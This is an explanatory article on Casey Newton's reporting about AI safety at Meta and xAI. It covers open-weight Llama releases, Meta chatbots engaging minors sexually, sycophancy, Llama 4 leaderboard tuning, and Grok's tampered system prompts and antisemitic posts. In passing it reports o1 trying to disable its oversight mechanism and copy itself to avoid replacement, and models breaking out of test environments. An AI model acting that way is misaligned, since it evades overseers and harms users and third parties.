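# Casey Newton on AI safety at Meta and xAI

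## Who is Casey Newton, and how does he approach AI risk?

Casey Newton (born 1980) is an American technology journalist and the founder of Platformer, a newsletter about large technology companies. He reported on the state legislature for *The Arizona Republic*, then moved to San Francisco to write about technology. From 2013 to 2020 he worked at The Verge, a technology news site, where he became Silicon Valley editor. According to his Platformer biography, he founded the newsletter in October 2020, and it covers "the intersection of tech and democracy". The newsletter has covered Meta, Google, TikTok and Twitter (now X) and, since late 2022, has increasingly covered companies that build AI, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

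He also hosted *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, with the technology columnist Kevin Roose from autumn 2022 until September 2026. Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that they had pitched it in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few weeks into the run and AI became the show's main subject. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests, and Newton says the hosts asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. In October 2026 he and Roose started *Machine Gods*, which their company makes in partnership with NPR (2026), the American public radio network. It appears twice a week as a podcast, and NPR plans a radio version for early 2027.

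### How a Platformer edition is built

The May 2023 and December 2024 editions have the same structure. Each opens with a long column on one subject, in which Newton reports, quotes people and argues. Two lists of links follow, "Governing" and "Industry", and then some jokes from social media. Each item in the lists summarizes another outlet's story in a sentence or two and credits the reporter, and some items end with a remark.

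The December 2024 edition has 33 of these items. One reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not expect Musk to use his new political power against his rivals, with the comment "Well, he should!" Another covers Musk's plan to expand xAI's Colossus supercomputer to a million graphics processors and adds that this would cost more than xAI had raised so far.

Remarks like these show little more than which way Newton leans, because they rest on other people's reporting and come without reasons. He may not have written all of them. One item in the May 2023 edition mentions "Casey" in the third person, and Platformer had a second writer, Zoë Schiffer, at the time. Newton's columns are a far better guide to what he thinks, because in them he lays out evidence and commits to a position.

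The lists also date mainly from the newsletter's earlier years. In April 2026 Newton announced that he would do more original reporting and less aggregation and analysis. Roush (2026), in *How one independent tech journalist is competing with AI*, attributes the change to competition from AI. Software agents can now gather the morning's links overnight, and a chatbot can explain what a piece of news means. According to New Lilliputian's *Newsletter Content Strategy Is Changing*, free subscribers now get one column a week, and paying subscribers get a second, a "reporter's notebook", on Thursdays.

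### "Real and dangerous"

Newton's general view of AI risk goes back to the first months after ChatGPT's release. In Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI* (May 2023), he compared the views of two eminent researchers. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, partly to warn about misinformation, lost jobs and killer robots. Jürgen Schmidhuber thought good actors with AI could counter most of what bad actors did with it. Newton could not say which was right, though he noted that more researchers shared Hinton's worries. He had also talked with safety researchers who wanted a long halt to AI development. They convinced him that the public had not grappled with the risks enough, but he reported their call for a halt without endorsing it.

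Newton added a paragraph to Platformer's About page, writing that AI poses "serious and potentially existential risks to life as we know it". An existential risk is one that threatens the survival of humanity or its civilisation. He did not settle whether, as the writer Max Read had worried, constant warnings of doom serve as advertising for the companies that build the technology.

By December 2024 he was less torn. He had just attended the Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI engineers, safety researchers and policy people, and in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* he sorted AI's critics into two camps. Those outside the industry, who write about AI on social networks and in newsletters, think it "is fake and sucks". Newton sided with the critics inside the industry, who work at the labs or study their models and think AI is "real and dangerous".

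Newton called AI "real," meaning that it was a genuine innovation that could sustain a large industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He argued that such bets, taken together, usually succeed. He also keeps a file of surprising uses of AI, which by then included detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh.

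His evidence that AI is "dangerous" was thinner. Amazon's chief security officer had told the Wall Street Journal that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, but the figure does not separate out the attacks that used AI. Newton also cited OpenAI's own report on its model o1. In 5% of tests where o1 was pursuing a goal and had reason to expect a shutdown, it tried to disable the mechanism overseeing it. In 2% of cases where it found memos about its replacement, it tried to copy itself elsewhere. Newton conceded that OpenAI had given the model free rein to be devious, but thought the results should still give people pause.

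Newton complained that skeptics focused on what AI did badly while engineers kept extending what it could do. His main example was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong but GPT-4 later answered correctly. Marcus told Newton by email that newer models are often trained on the examples critics publish and still fail on slight variations.

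### The skeptics reply

Marcus answered within a day with *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed with Newton that society should prepare now for more dangerous AI, that nobody can guarantee a chatbot will be honest or harmless, and that AI needs a regulator. He objected mainly to the two camps, arguing that a system's stupidity can make it dangerous. A model that cannot tell fact from fiction can produce propaganda, and one that makes things up could end up choosing targets for a weapon. He also complained that Newton had linked him to the view that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) would vanish like a crypto fad. Marcus expects human-level AI to arrive eventually, with language models as one component. Newton's column states this correctly, but well after the passage he objected to.

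David Karpf makes a more useful version of the same objection in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who generally admires Newton's reporting, distinguishes two ways a technology can fail the public. It can work as intended but at a scale that has consequences nobody wanted, or institutions can come to depend on it while it is still flawed. His example is ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to tell police where a gun has gone off. Early coverage focused on whether a city should want that much surveillance. Years later, an audit in New York found that the system was wasting officers' time because it was not accurate enough. According to Karpf, Newton takes the first kind of failure seriously but classes concerns about the second as "fake and sucks".

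Karpf also asked whose wrong predictions deserve forgiveness. Skeptics had underestimated AI's progress, but Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Musk had promised self-driving cars for a decade. Karpf would be hardest on the people with the most money and power behind their forecasts. He thought Newton leaned towards "the optimists and the builders".

Marcus collected less polite responses in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. The writer Edward Ongweso Jr. found the column lazy and close to corporate copy, and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane called it a strawman. Ed Zitron, another critic of the industry, accused Newton of repeating whatever Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told him about the metaverse. Newton's 2025 coverage of Meta does not fit that charge well. One subtitle from that spring describes sexually explicit chats involving minors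 as a lesson Meta "is determined to learn the hard way".

Benjamin Riley, who writes about education, counted at least nine groups of skeptics where Newton had seen one. Willison (2024) noted Riley's count in *11th December 2024* and cheerfully accepted a place among the "technical" skeptics. Belshaw offered Newton some support, reprinting his closing appeal to the skeptics in *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*. Newton responded in a Platformer column for paying subscribers, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Karpf summarized it as Newton standing by his framing, and Marcus said it accused skeptics of intellectual dishonesty.

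Two years later, both sides can claim some support. Newton was right that AI had not hit a ceiling. In *Introducing Machine Gods* (2026), he and Roose described software solving decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon. Marcus had listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had robustly solved. His narrower claim, that more data and computing power would not be enough without new ideas, is harder to judge because the labs did add new methods, beginning with "reasoning" models like o1.

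Marcus was right about the two camps, and his own later writing is the best evidence. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) doubted that OpenAI's newest model amounted to human-level AI but still wanted the company stopped, because he did not trust its judgement. That position doesn't fit Newton's 2024 scheme. The October 2026 scheme is better. Newton and Roose now put skeptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender at one pole, as people who think language models are too flawed to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They put accelerationists, who want government to speed up the technology, at the other. They call their own position between the two "AI realism", by which they mean treating no outcome as inevitable, taking warnings of catastrophe seriously and leaving room for enthusiasm.

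### Flawed messengers

The people best placed to warn about AI may also be the ones selling it, and Newton wrote two columns in one week of September 2026 about how far to believe them. In the subtitle of the first, *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), he calls the labs "lousy messengers" on safety but says it would be foolish to ignore them. Two days later, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) wrote that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and trying to write their own regulations.

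Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted Newton's second column. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were gambling with people's lives. His post drew 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

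Newton points out that Hubinger was saying similar things in 2022, before Anthropic's chatbot Claude existed. That counts against the idea that this is marketing, at least for Hubinger, who had no product to advertise at the time. It doesn't show that the 10% figure is accurate, and Newton doesn't claim that it is. In Newton's account, the record of incidents had changed since then. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. Newton discloses at the start of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

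### What content moderation taught him to ask

Before he turned to AI, Newton mainly covered content moderation, or how platforms decide which posts to remove. At The Verge he reported on the contract workers who reviewed violent and abusive posts for Facebook, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. In the winter of 2023–24, his newsletter, Platformer, covered X's decision to let the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones return, a case before Meta's Oversight Board (the panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions) and Nazi publications on Substack, which then hosted Platformer. He moved the newsletter off Substack in January 2024 over the company's handling of those publications.

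Reporters who cover content moderation learn to ask who can change a product, who is told when it changes, and who is responsible for the harm. Newton brought those questions to AI, along with some regret about his earlier coverage. In the May 2023 column, he wrote that he and many colleagues would cover 2010 to 2016 differently if they could, because they had thought too little about what the growth of social networks would do. His background also shows in his defence of chatbots. When Marcus said that nobody could guarantee a chatbot's honesty, Newton replied that Google, X and Facebook offer no such guarantee either. This is an odd defence, because Newton spent years documenting what went wrong on those platforms.

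The same questions help to explain three terms that recur in his writing on Meta and xAI.

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. A company that releases a model with **open weights**, which Newton and Meta often call "open source", publishes that file. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it, including its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Newton was already writing in December 2024 that he feared the harms once people could download a model as strong as o1 to a laptop.

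A **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before any user's message. It can control the chatbot's tone or bar it from discussing certain subjects. Changing it requires no new training, so one employee with the right access can alter how a chatbot treats millions of people within minutes. Those people may never learn of the change unless the company publishes the prompt.

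A **safety framework** is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can use it to check whether the company does what it promised.

### Meta and xAI

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes most of its money from advertising. From 2023 to 2025 it released Llama, a family of open-weight language models that Newton has discussed in several columns, and it built a chatbot, Meta AI, into its apps. In June 2025 it gathered its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. Its 2026 line, Muse, includes the models Muse Spark and Muse Wonder and a personal agent also called Muse. Because Meta's apps reach billions of people, a chatbot added to them has a huge audience, including children, from the first day.

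xAI is much younger. Musk founded it in 2023, merged it with X in 2025 and sold the combined company to SpaceX, his rocket company, in 2026. Its chatbot, Grok, answers people privately, as ChatGPT does, but it also replies in public to users on X, and those replies are the starting point for much of what Newton has written about it. A bad answer from most chatbots reaches one person. A bad answer from Grok can reach a whole social network, and Musk controls both the chatbot and the network's moderation rules.

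## What has he argued about Meta's open models and superintelligence lab?

Newton made his main argument about Meta and catastrophic risk on 23 July 2024, the day the company released Llama 3.1. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight language model. Since then he has written more often about how Meta's chatbots affect their users and whether Zuckerberg's AI spending makes business sense.

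### Why Meta gave Llama away

Newton was first interested in Llama as a business question. He asked in the subtitle of Platformer's *Meta bets bigger on AI*, from January 2024, how Meta would profit from building some of the best models and giving them away. Three months later, in Platformer's *How Meta is paving the way for synthetic social networks*, he treated the price as an advantage. Meta charged nothing while rivals charged $20 a month for their premium models, and it could put its assistant in front of the 3.19 billion people who used its apps every day.

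He gave a fuller answer in his Llama 3.1 column, Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. Outside developers would improve the model, and Meta could save time and money by using their work in its own systems. Later it could build money-making products on top of the model. Newton added a motive Meta hadn't stated, which was to hold back OpenAI by giving away an equivalent of OpenAI's core product. He compared Llama to Google's free Docs and OpenAI's models to Microsoft's paid Office.

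Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, told Newton that Llama was beating some of the leading models and was close to the others. Newton had tried the main chatbots and could hardly tell them apart. That was bad news for companies selling subscriptions, but less of a problem for Meta, which sold advertising.

He thought the risks to Meta itself were regulation and damage to its reputation. President Biden's 2023 executive order had called on developers using more than a certain amount of computing power to notify the government and run safety tests. Some advocates of open models, including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, argued that such rules would end up outlawing open development and leave a handful of companies in control.

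### Zuckerberg's safety case and Newton's reply

Zuckerberg published an essay alongside the model. LWN (2024), a news site about free software, quoted his view that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". Newton's column covers two of Zuckerberg's arguments for this view.

One of Zuckerberg's arguments is about unintended harm, which he thought covered most of what people fear from AI, including most of the truly catastrophic scenarios. He argued that more people will find a system's faults if anyone can examine it, and said open source software had historically been more secure for this reason. The other argument is about what a model adds to the information people already have. Models learn from material on the internet, so Zuckerberg wanted critics to ask whether a model could help someone do more harm than a quick web search.

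Newton accepted both arguments for the models of the day, which in his view did little more than repeat their training data. He was less sure the arguments would hold once freely available software could "reason, scheme, and execute complex plans". A search engine is a fair comparison for a model that only supplies information, but a poor one for a model that also carries out tasks, which is the kind Meta was trying to build. Cox had told him that the next big advances would come when models could solve problems in several steps, get to know their users and act for them online.

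Newton's other objection in the column was that Meta might be unable to shut down a dangerous model. A company such as OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls, so it can stop serving one that turns out to be dangerous. Meta loses that option once it publishes a model's weights, and Newton doubted that it could build an equivalent "killswitch".

Most developers would not run the largest Llama themselves, because it needed very expensive hardware. Meta had arranged for 25 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, to offer Llama 3.1 through their cloud services, and those companies could presumably withdraw it. But withdrawing it would do little to stop the people Newton was worried about, since anyone planning to misuse a model has a good reason to keep a private copy. Zuckerberg's argument about scrutiny is weaker for the same reason, because although outsiders may well find a fault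 in an open model sooner, Meta cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

Still, Newton saw little reason to fear Llama 3.1 and wrote only that Meta's case would be "worth revisiting" as AI grew more powerful. He did not say which abilities should rule out a release, or who should decide. Less than five months later, he feared a downloadable model as strong as o1.

There is also evidence of harm from open-weight models that are much less capable. Fortune interviewed 18 AI developers and founders about uncensored companion chatbots, some of which offer sexual role-play involving children. They said OpenAI's technology had started the market and Meta's release of Llama had accelerated it. Llama was already good enough for these bots, which need a fluent model whose restrictions a developer can remove, but not one that can scheme or carry out plans.

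### Chatbots and children

Newton's columns in the spring of 2025 were about chatbots that Meta ran itself and could change at any time. The first, Platformer's *Meta has a chatbot problem*, appeared on 28 April, after the Wall Street Journal tested the bots in Meta's apps. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the findings, Meta AI and user-made chatbots would take part in sexual conversations and sometimes escalate them, even when the user was underage or the bot was playing a child. Bots with celebrities' voices did the same. Zuckerberg had reportedly pushed for looser guardrails, including a romantic role-play exception to the ban on explicit content.

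Meta did not deny that the bots behaved this way, but it criticized the test. According to ACS, a spokesperson called the scenarios "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta still stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play, and made it harder to get the celebrity voices to engage in explicit talk.

Meta's defence looked weaker by August, when Reuters obtained the company's internal chatbot rules. Silverman (2025), in *Why Did Meta’s AI Policy Let Chatbots Have ‘Sensual’ Conversations With Kids?*, quotes a passage that allowed bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example was addressed to an eight-year-old boy. The rules apparently stood until Reuters asked about them that month, after which Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called the examples erroneous. In April Meta had blamed testers for manipulating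 its products, but that can't explain a written policy that somebody at Meta had to draft.

The Decoder (2025) reported that a second spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Meta made what she called "interim changes", which limited teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity and kept them away from personas such as "Step Mom".

Newton and Roose interviewed Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter behind the story, on *Is This an A.I. Bubble?* (2025), the 22 August episode of their podcast Hard Fork. They gave the segment a clearly critical title, "Meta's Missing Morals". Newton doesn't seem to have written a separate column about the rules. Platformer's list of Meta columns goes straight from one about the company's hiring that June to one about the Trump administration fighting Zuckerberg's battles abroad.

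### Flattery, friendship and the leaderboard

The day after his column on explicit chats, Newton wrote about AI flattery in Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend*. Meta had just launched a separate Meta AI app at LlamaCon, its first conference for Llama developers.

He started from what he knew about social networks. A feed such as Instagram's has to use limited signals to guess what people want. A chatbot can ask them about their relationships and feelings, remember the answers and use them to simulate understanding. Training makes the problem worse because companies adjust their models according to which answers people prefer, and people mostly prefer flattery. Anthropic's researchers had described this tendency in 2023. Newton expected that a company that earns money from attention and believes it is in a race for survival would give people what they like.

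Part of Meta AI's system prompt had become public that week through Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta engineer. In it, Meta instructed the chatbot to avoid being neutral and to show personality, "edgy over prudish". A Meta spokesperson told Newton that the aim was to make conversations enjoyable and interesting, not to drive engagement. Newton asked whether those two aims were really different.

The column also discusses OpenAI, which had just withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT congratulate someone for giving up prescribed medication. Newton credited OpenAI with recognizing the problem, but he thought it and Meta were still under the same pressure to flatter users.

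Near the end he connects flattery to the larger risks he had written about in 2024. He argues that when people reward compliments and mark down criticism, they teach models to hide their honest observations, which could make stronger models harder to align or even to understand. This is the weakest step in the column, because a model that has learned to praise a bad poem may simply produce praise without hiding a contrary judgement. His evidence shows that training encourages flattery, which is a good reason to worry about users who ask a chatbot to confirm a delusion, but it doesn't show that flattery grows into deliberate deception.

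Newton's example of Meta exploiting flattery was Llama 4. The model had done well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Newton covered the controversy in April 2025 in Platformer's *Meta gets rebuked over benchmark gaming*, and in the flattery column he mentioned a theory that Meta had tuned the model to please the voters. Zuckerberg soon confirmed the tuning, saying his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could reach the top (Willison, 2025). The version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. Zuckerberg said that companies can game these rankings, so Meta would pay more attention to what people said about its products. He did not say whether the tuning relied on flattery, so that part of the theory is unconfirmed.

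Zuckerberg made these remarks on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an interview that also covered AI friends, therapists and girlfriends. FlowingData (2025) reprinted the best-known passage, in which he said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15. He thought AI companions would probably not replace in-person friendships. In the subtitle of Platformer's *Mark Zuckerberg on bots and benchmarks*, Newton puts "healthy" in quotation marks and describes loneliness as a "market opportunity". The piece came a few days after the column on flattery, and its point is easy to follow. If people are lonely and a company profits when they talk to its software, the company has little reason to encourage them to meet other people.

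Zuckerberg was right that people want more connection than they have, and some do get comfort from chatbots. Researchers at Data & Society who study this kind of use accept this in comments published by Tech Policy Press. But they think a disclaimer at the start of a chat is not enough to keep people aware that they are talking to a fiction, especially when the bot has a profile picture and appears in the same kind of window as their friends.

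### The superintelligence lab

Newton's reporting on Meta's new AI division was mostly about whether the company could recover from Llama 4. In June 2025 Bloomberg and the New York Times reported that Meta would pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems, and that Scale's 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta to lead a team working on superhuman AI. Newton spent a day talking to people close to the deal and confirmed many of the details in Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* before either company had announced the deal.

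One of his sources said Scale expected to lose Google DeepMind and OpenAI as customers, because they would not want Meta to learn how they used Scale's services. Meta had agreed to spend far more with Scale as part of the deal. Newton also noted that former content moderators had sued both Meta and Scale over their labour practices, a subject he knew well from his work at The Verge.

Meta announced the deal that Thursday. The final figure was $14.3 billion, which valued Scale at more than $29 billion, and Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Fortune (2025). At the end of the month, Zuckerberg told employees about Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that Fortune (2025) quoted. He called Meta "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world", partly because it could build more computing power than smaller labs.

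Zuckerberg was also trying to hire leading researchers from other labs. In the subtitle of Platformer's *Meta's five biggest AI problems*, Newton agreed that the company needed new talent but wrote that "blank checks aren't going as far as they used to". Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, put the offers at hundreds of millions of dollars each, and sometimes more than $1 billion. They see the Scale investment as a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Labs. So Meta did acquire people who knew how to test models for danger, but this doesn't show how much influence they had there.

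### Meta revisits its own argument

Newton's 2024 prediction came true in July 2025, perhaps sooner than he expected, when Zuckerberg published a memo promising "personal superintelligence", meaning a very capable AI for each person's own goals. A year after calling open models the safer choice, Zuckerberg acknowledged in the memo that Meta might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Platformer's list of Meta columns has nothing on the memo either, so Newton seems not to have written a column about it, even though it was a large concession to his own argument.

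Meta was more cautious with its next models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the company planned open versions of them, but that Wang had indicated some of the largest would stay proprietary. Meta kept Muse Spark closed that month, citing safety as one reason. Newton again focused on competition. *Meta launches new AI models*, the aggregator PulseAugur's entry for his column *Meta has a new model*, quotes his summary that Meta says it is back in the race, "but the race keeps getting faster".

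Besides safety, Meta had a commercial reason to keep a model closed. By July 2026 it was selling developers access to Muse Spark 1.1, and Wang told Heath (2026), in *Why Meta is selling AI models now*, that the company saw this as a real business. In 2024 Meta had told Newton that it had no plans to sell subscriptions to its AI, so it had no sales to lose by releasing free weights. Once it was charging for access, free weights would compete with its own product. The memo shows that Zuckerberg had come to accept Newton's worry in principle, but we can't tell from the closed release how much that worry mattered compared with the money.

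Meta then partly changed course again. On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone", arguing for wide access to superintelligence. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, found it closer to a spending plan "in search of a philosophy". Meta introduced Glimmer, a new series of open models, alongside the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had trained them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, in this case the proprietary Muse Spark. In October Meta also released the weights of Muse Spark Open.

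Zuckerberg now relied heavily on competition with China. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* cites the rapid improvement of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as the background. This argument is harder for Newton to answer than the two from 2024. If a Chinese company has already published a model of similar strength, Meta prevents little by withholding its own. But the argument only works for models no stronger than those already available, and it doesn't justify being the first to release something more dangerous.

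Meta also said that its independent directors would have authority over the safety criteria for future releases. A check before release makes sense because Meta can't fully control an open-weight model after publishing it. The check's effectiveness depends on the criteria and on whether the directors would block a release that Zuckerberg wanted.

### Doubts about Muse

Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026. It can fill out forms, book tables and pay bills for people who connect it to their email, bank accounts and other services. The agent resembles the models Cox had described to Newton two years earlier, which would act for people online.

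Newton wrote two columns about Muse two days apart, and in both he mainly asked whether people would want it. In the subtitle of the first, *Muse is having a moment* (Newton, 2026), he asks whether consumer agents are "the future — or a mirage". He explains his doubts again in the second, *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (Newton, 2026). He finds agents tiring to manage because they keep needing new tasks, asking for approval and producing work he has to check. To him they feel more like interns than coworkers. He could imagine managers trying Muse but had trouble seeing it as a fast-growing consumer product.

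Newton had watched Meta do something similar before. In 2016 the company opened Messenger to bots that could take orders or deliver headlines, and by 2018 it was winding the project down. Zuckerberg had also said that billions of people would spend their time in the metaverse, and Meta's Reality Labs division had lost more than $85 billion since 2021. Now Zuckerberg was making a similar claim about Muse, which was less than a month old, and Newton saw "more than a little reason to doubt him".

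He suspected that Meta also needed a good story for investors, since it planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. Zuckerberg said on stage that "millions" had tried Muse. The day before, The Information had reported that it had more than 500,000 users in its first week. Meta's Threads app had reached 100 million users in five days.

Threads is a harsh comparison, because joining a social app requires much less of a new user than giving an agent access to a bank account. Muse also found an audience quickly. Azhar (2026) pointed out in *Your agent, whose interests?*, published the day after Newton's second column, that it had become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That ranking shows that people were curious, but Newton doubted whether they would keep managing an agent after the first few weeks. Azhar took the demand as real and worried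 about its consequences. He wrote that if such agents work, they will stand between people and everything they buy, and he saw a possible conflict of interest in Meta running one.

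## What has he argued about xAI and Grok?

Newton made his main argument about Grok in May 2025, in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The title refers to a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white people with immigrants. Newton worried that people were treating Grok as a referee when its owner could change its answers at any time. X users were by then tagging Grok to settle their arguments, and Musk was advertising it as the most "based" chatbot, which Newton explained as the one least compromised by liberal dogma.

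### Two changes to the prompt

In February 2025, X users discovered that xAI's system prompt for Grok briefly kept it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering and a co-founder, said an employee had "pushed the change without asking", according to a Business Insider report excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025). The company reversed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who, it said, hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture.

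That explanation doesn't help xAI much. If a recent hire could change Grok's public answers about its owner without asking anyone, the company had no working check on such changes.

In the second incident, on 14 May, Grok spent several hours answering unrelated questions with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa. Wired found such replies to questions about HBO Max's new name, cuts to Medicaid and a baseball player's salary. Someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before announcing that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies and values but did not say who had made it.

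Newton didn't name a culprit either. He noted that Musk, who is from South Africa, often shares claims of violence and discrimination against white people there, and that the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that week. These facts suggest Musk may have been involved, but they don't show that he ordered the change.

Newton also warned that nobody should trust Grok's own account, because all chatbots make things up. Grok had told the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its instructions, and had produced what it presented as the new text. Newton relied instead on xAI's statement and on two computer scientists who had spoken to the news site 404 Media. They said that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly, with no regard for the effect on the rest of the system, would edit the system prompt.

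### Golden Gate Claude

Newton compared the incident with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot released in 2024 that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the subject. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10, and it answered a request for a love story with one about a car that couldn't wait to cross.

Whoever gave Grok its fixation only had to edit the text of its prompt, while Anthropic had to find the digital "neurons" in its model that organized concepts of the bridge and then amplify them.

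If a company publishes its chatbot's prompt, outsiders can spot a slanted instruction in it. Amplifying a concept inside the model leaves no instruction to read, so publishing prompts only helps outsiders catch the cruder kind of manipulation.

Newton took the same lesson from both cases. Whatever values chatbots may pick up from their training data, he wrote, "ultimately they express what their creators tell them to". His own column contains some evidence that this is too strong. Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, and Musk presumably hadn't asked for that. The two examples do show that a company can force a subject into a chatbot's answers. Making a chatbot argue its owner's politics persuasively is harder, and in May Grok brought up South Africa where it didn't fit the conversation.

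Newton also quoted the writer Max Read, who thought Musk's meddling might backfire. People may be in awe of an AI that seems to work like magic, but once they know its owner can control it, they have reason to be as suspicious of it as they are of a newspaper or a cable channel. But they have to notice the control first. Newton agreed that Grok's irrelevant replies had doomed this attempt, but he expected later ones to be "more subtle, relevant, and personalized".

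### Products that change without notice

The second half of the column is about the whole industry. Newton predicted that people would increasingly feel that "the AI is working against them" and gave four ways this could happen. A chatbot may flatter users to keep them talking. YouTube was testing a system that works out when viewers are most engaged with a video and shows them an ad at that point. Netflix was testing ads that look more like the programme they interrupt. Companies also constantly change their AI products without telling users.

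He thought the last of these was the most relevant to Grok, but he also criticized xAI's rivals. OpenAI's excessively flattering version of ChatGPT had also come from a silent update. Drew Breunig reviewed Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many "hotfixes", bits of text that Anthropic had added to deal with problems it discovered after release. Google had updated Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve its coding, but some early testers found it worse at other tasks.

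These cases don't all deserve the same complaint. One of Claude's hotfixes supplied the fact that Trump was president, because Claude's training data ended before he took office, and Newton called changes of this sort benign. Google's update helped programmers but made Gemini somewhat worse for other users. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May was trying to push a political claim on people who had asked about something else. Advance notice would have let Gemini's users plan around the change, but it wouldn't have made the Grok instruction acceptable. The column's strongest point is that, in every case, users had no say in the change and often no way to find out about it.

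xAI made three promises after the May incident:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It said the May change had got around its existing review process.
- It would hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Newton welcomed the first measure "if the company sticks with it". He called the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". He had some reason to doubt it would, because xAI had just missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. The company said it hoped the measures would increase trust in Grok as a "truth-seeking AI", and Newton replied that he didn't know why anyone would trust it after the past day.

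### "MechaHitler"

Grok went wrong again less than two months after the promises. Over the 4 July weekend, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, according to *No, Grok, No* by the AI blogger thezvi.

On Tuesday 8 July, an account using the name Cindy Steinberg cheered the deaths of children in the Texas floods. In *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, Tufekci (2025) describes how Grok tried to identify who was behind the account and began linking Jewish surnames to "anti-white hate". When someone asked who could best deal with the problem, it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game.

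xAI's staff shut Grok down and reset its instructions, according to Axios' *X's road from "everything app" to nothing app* (2025), on the eve of the launch of Musk's next model, Grok 4. The posts disappeared, and xAI said the same day that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, resigned less than 24 hours after the posts, though PC Gamer's *X CEO Linda Yaccarino calls it quits* (2025) cautions that the two events may be unconnected.

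Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please. That Saturday, xAI apologized for what it called Grok's "horrific behavior". NPR (2025) reported that the company blamed a coding update and said it had removed the code and rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse.

In the account that Willison (2025) reprinted, xAI also says it looked for the cause by running "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones make a difference. It blamed three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

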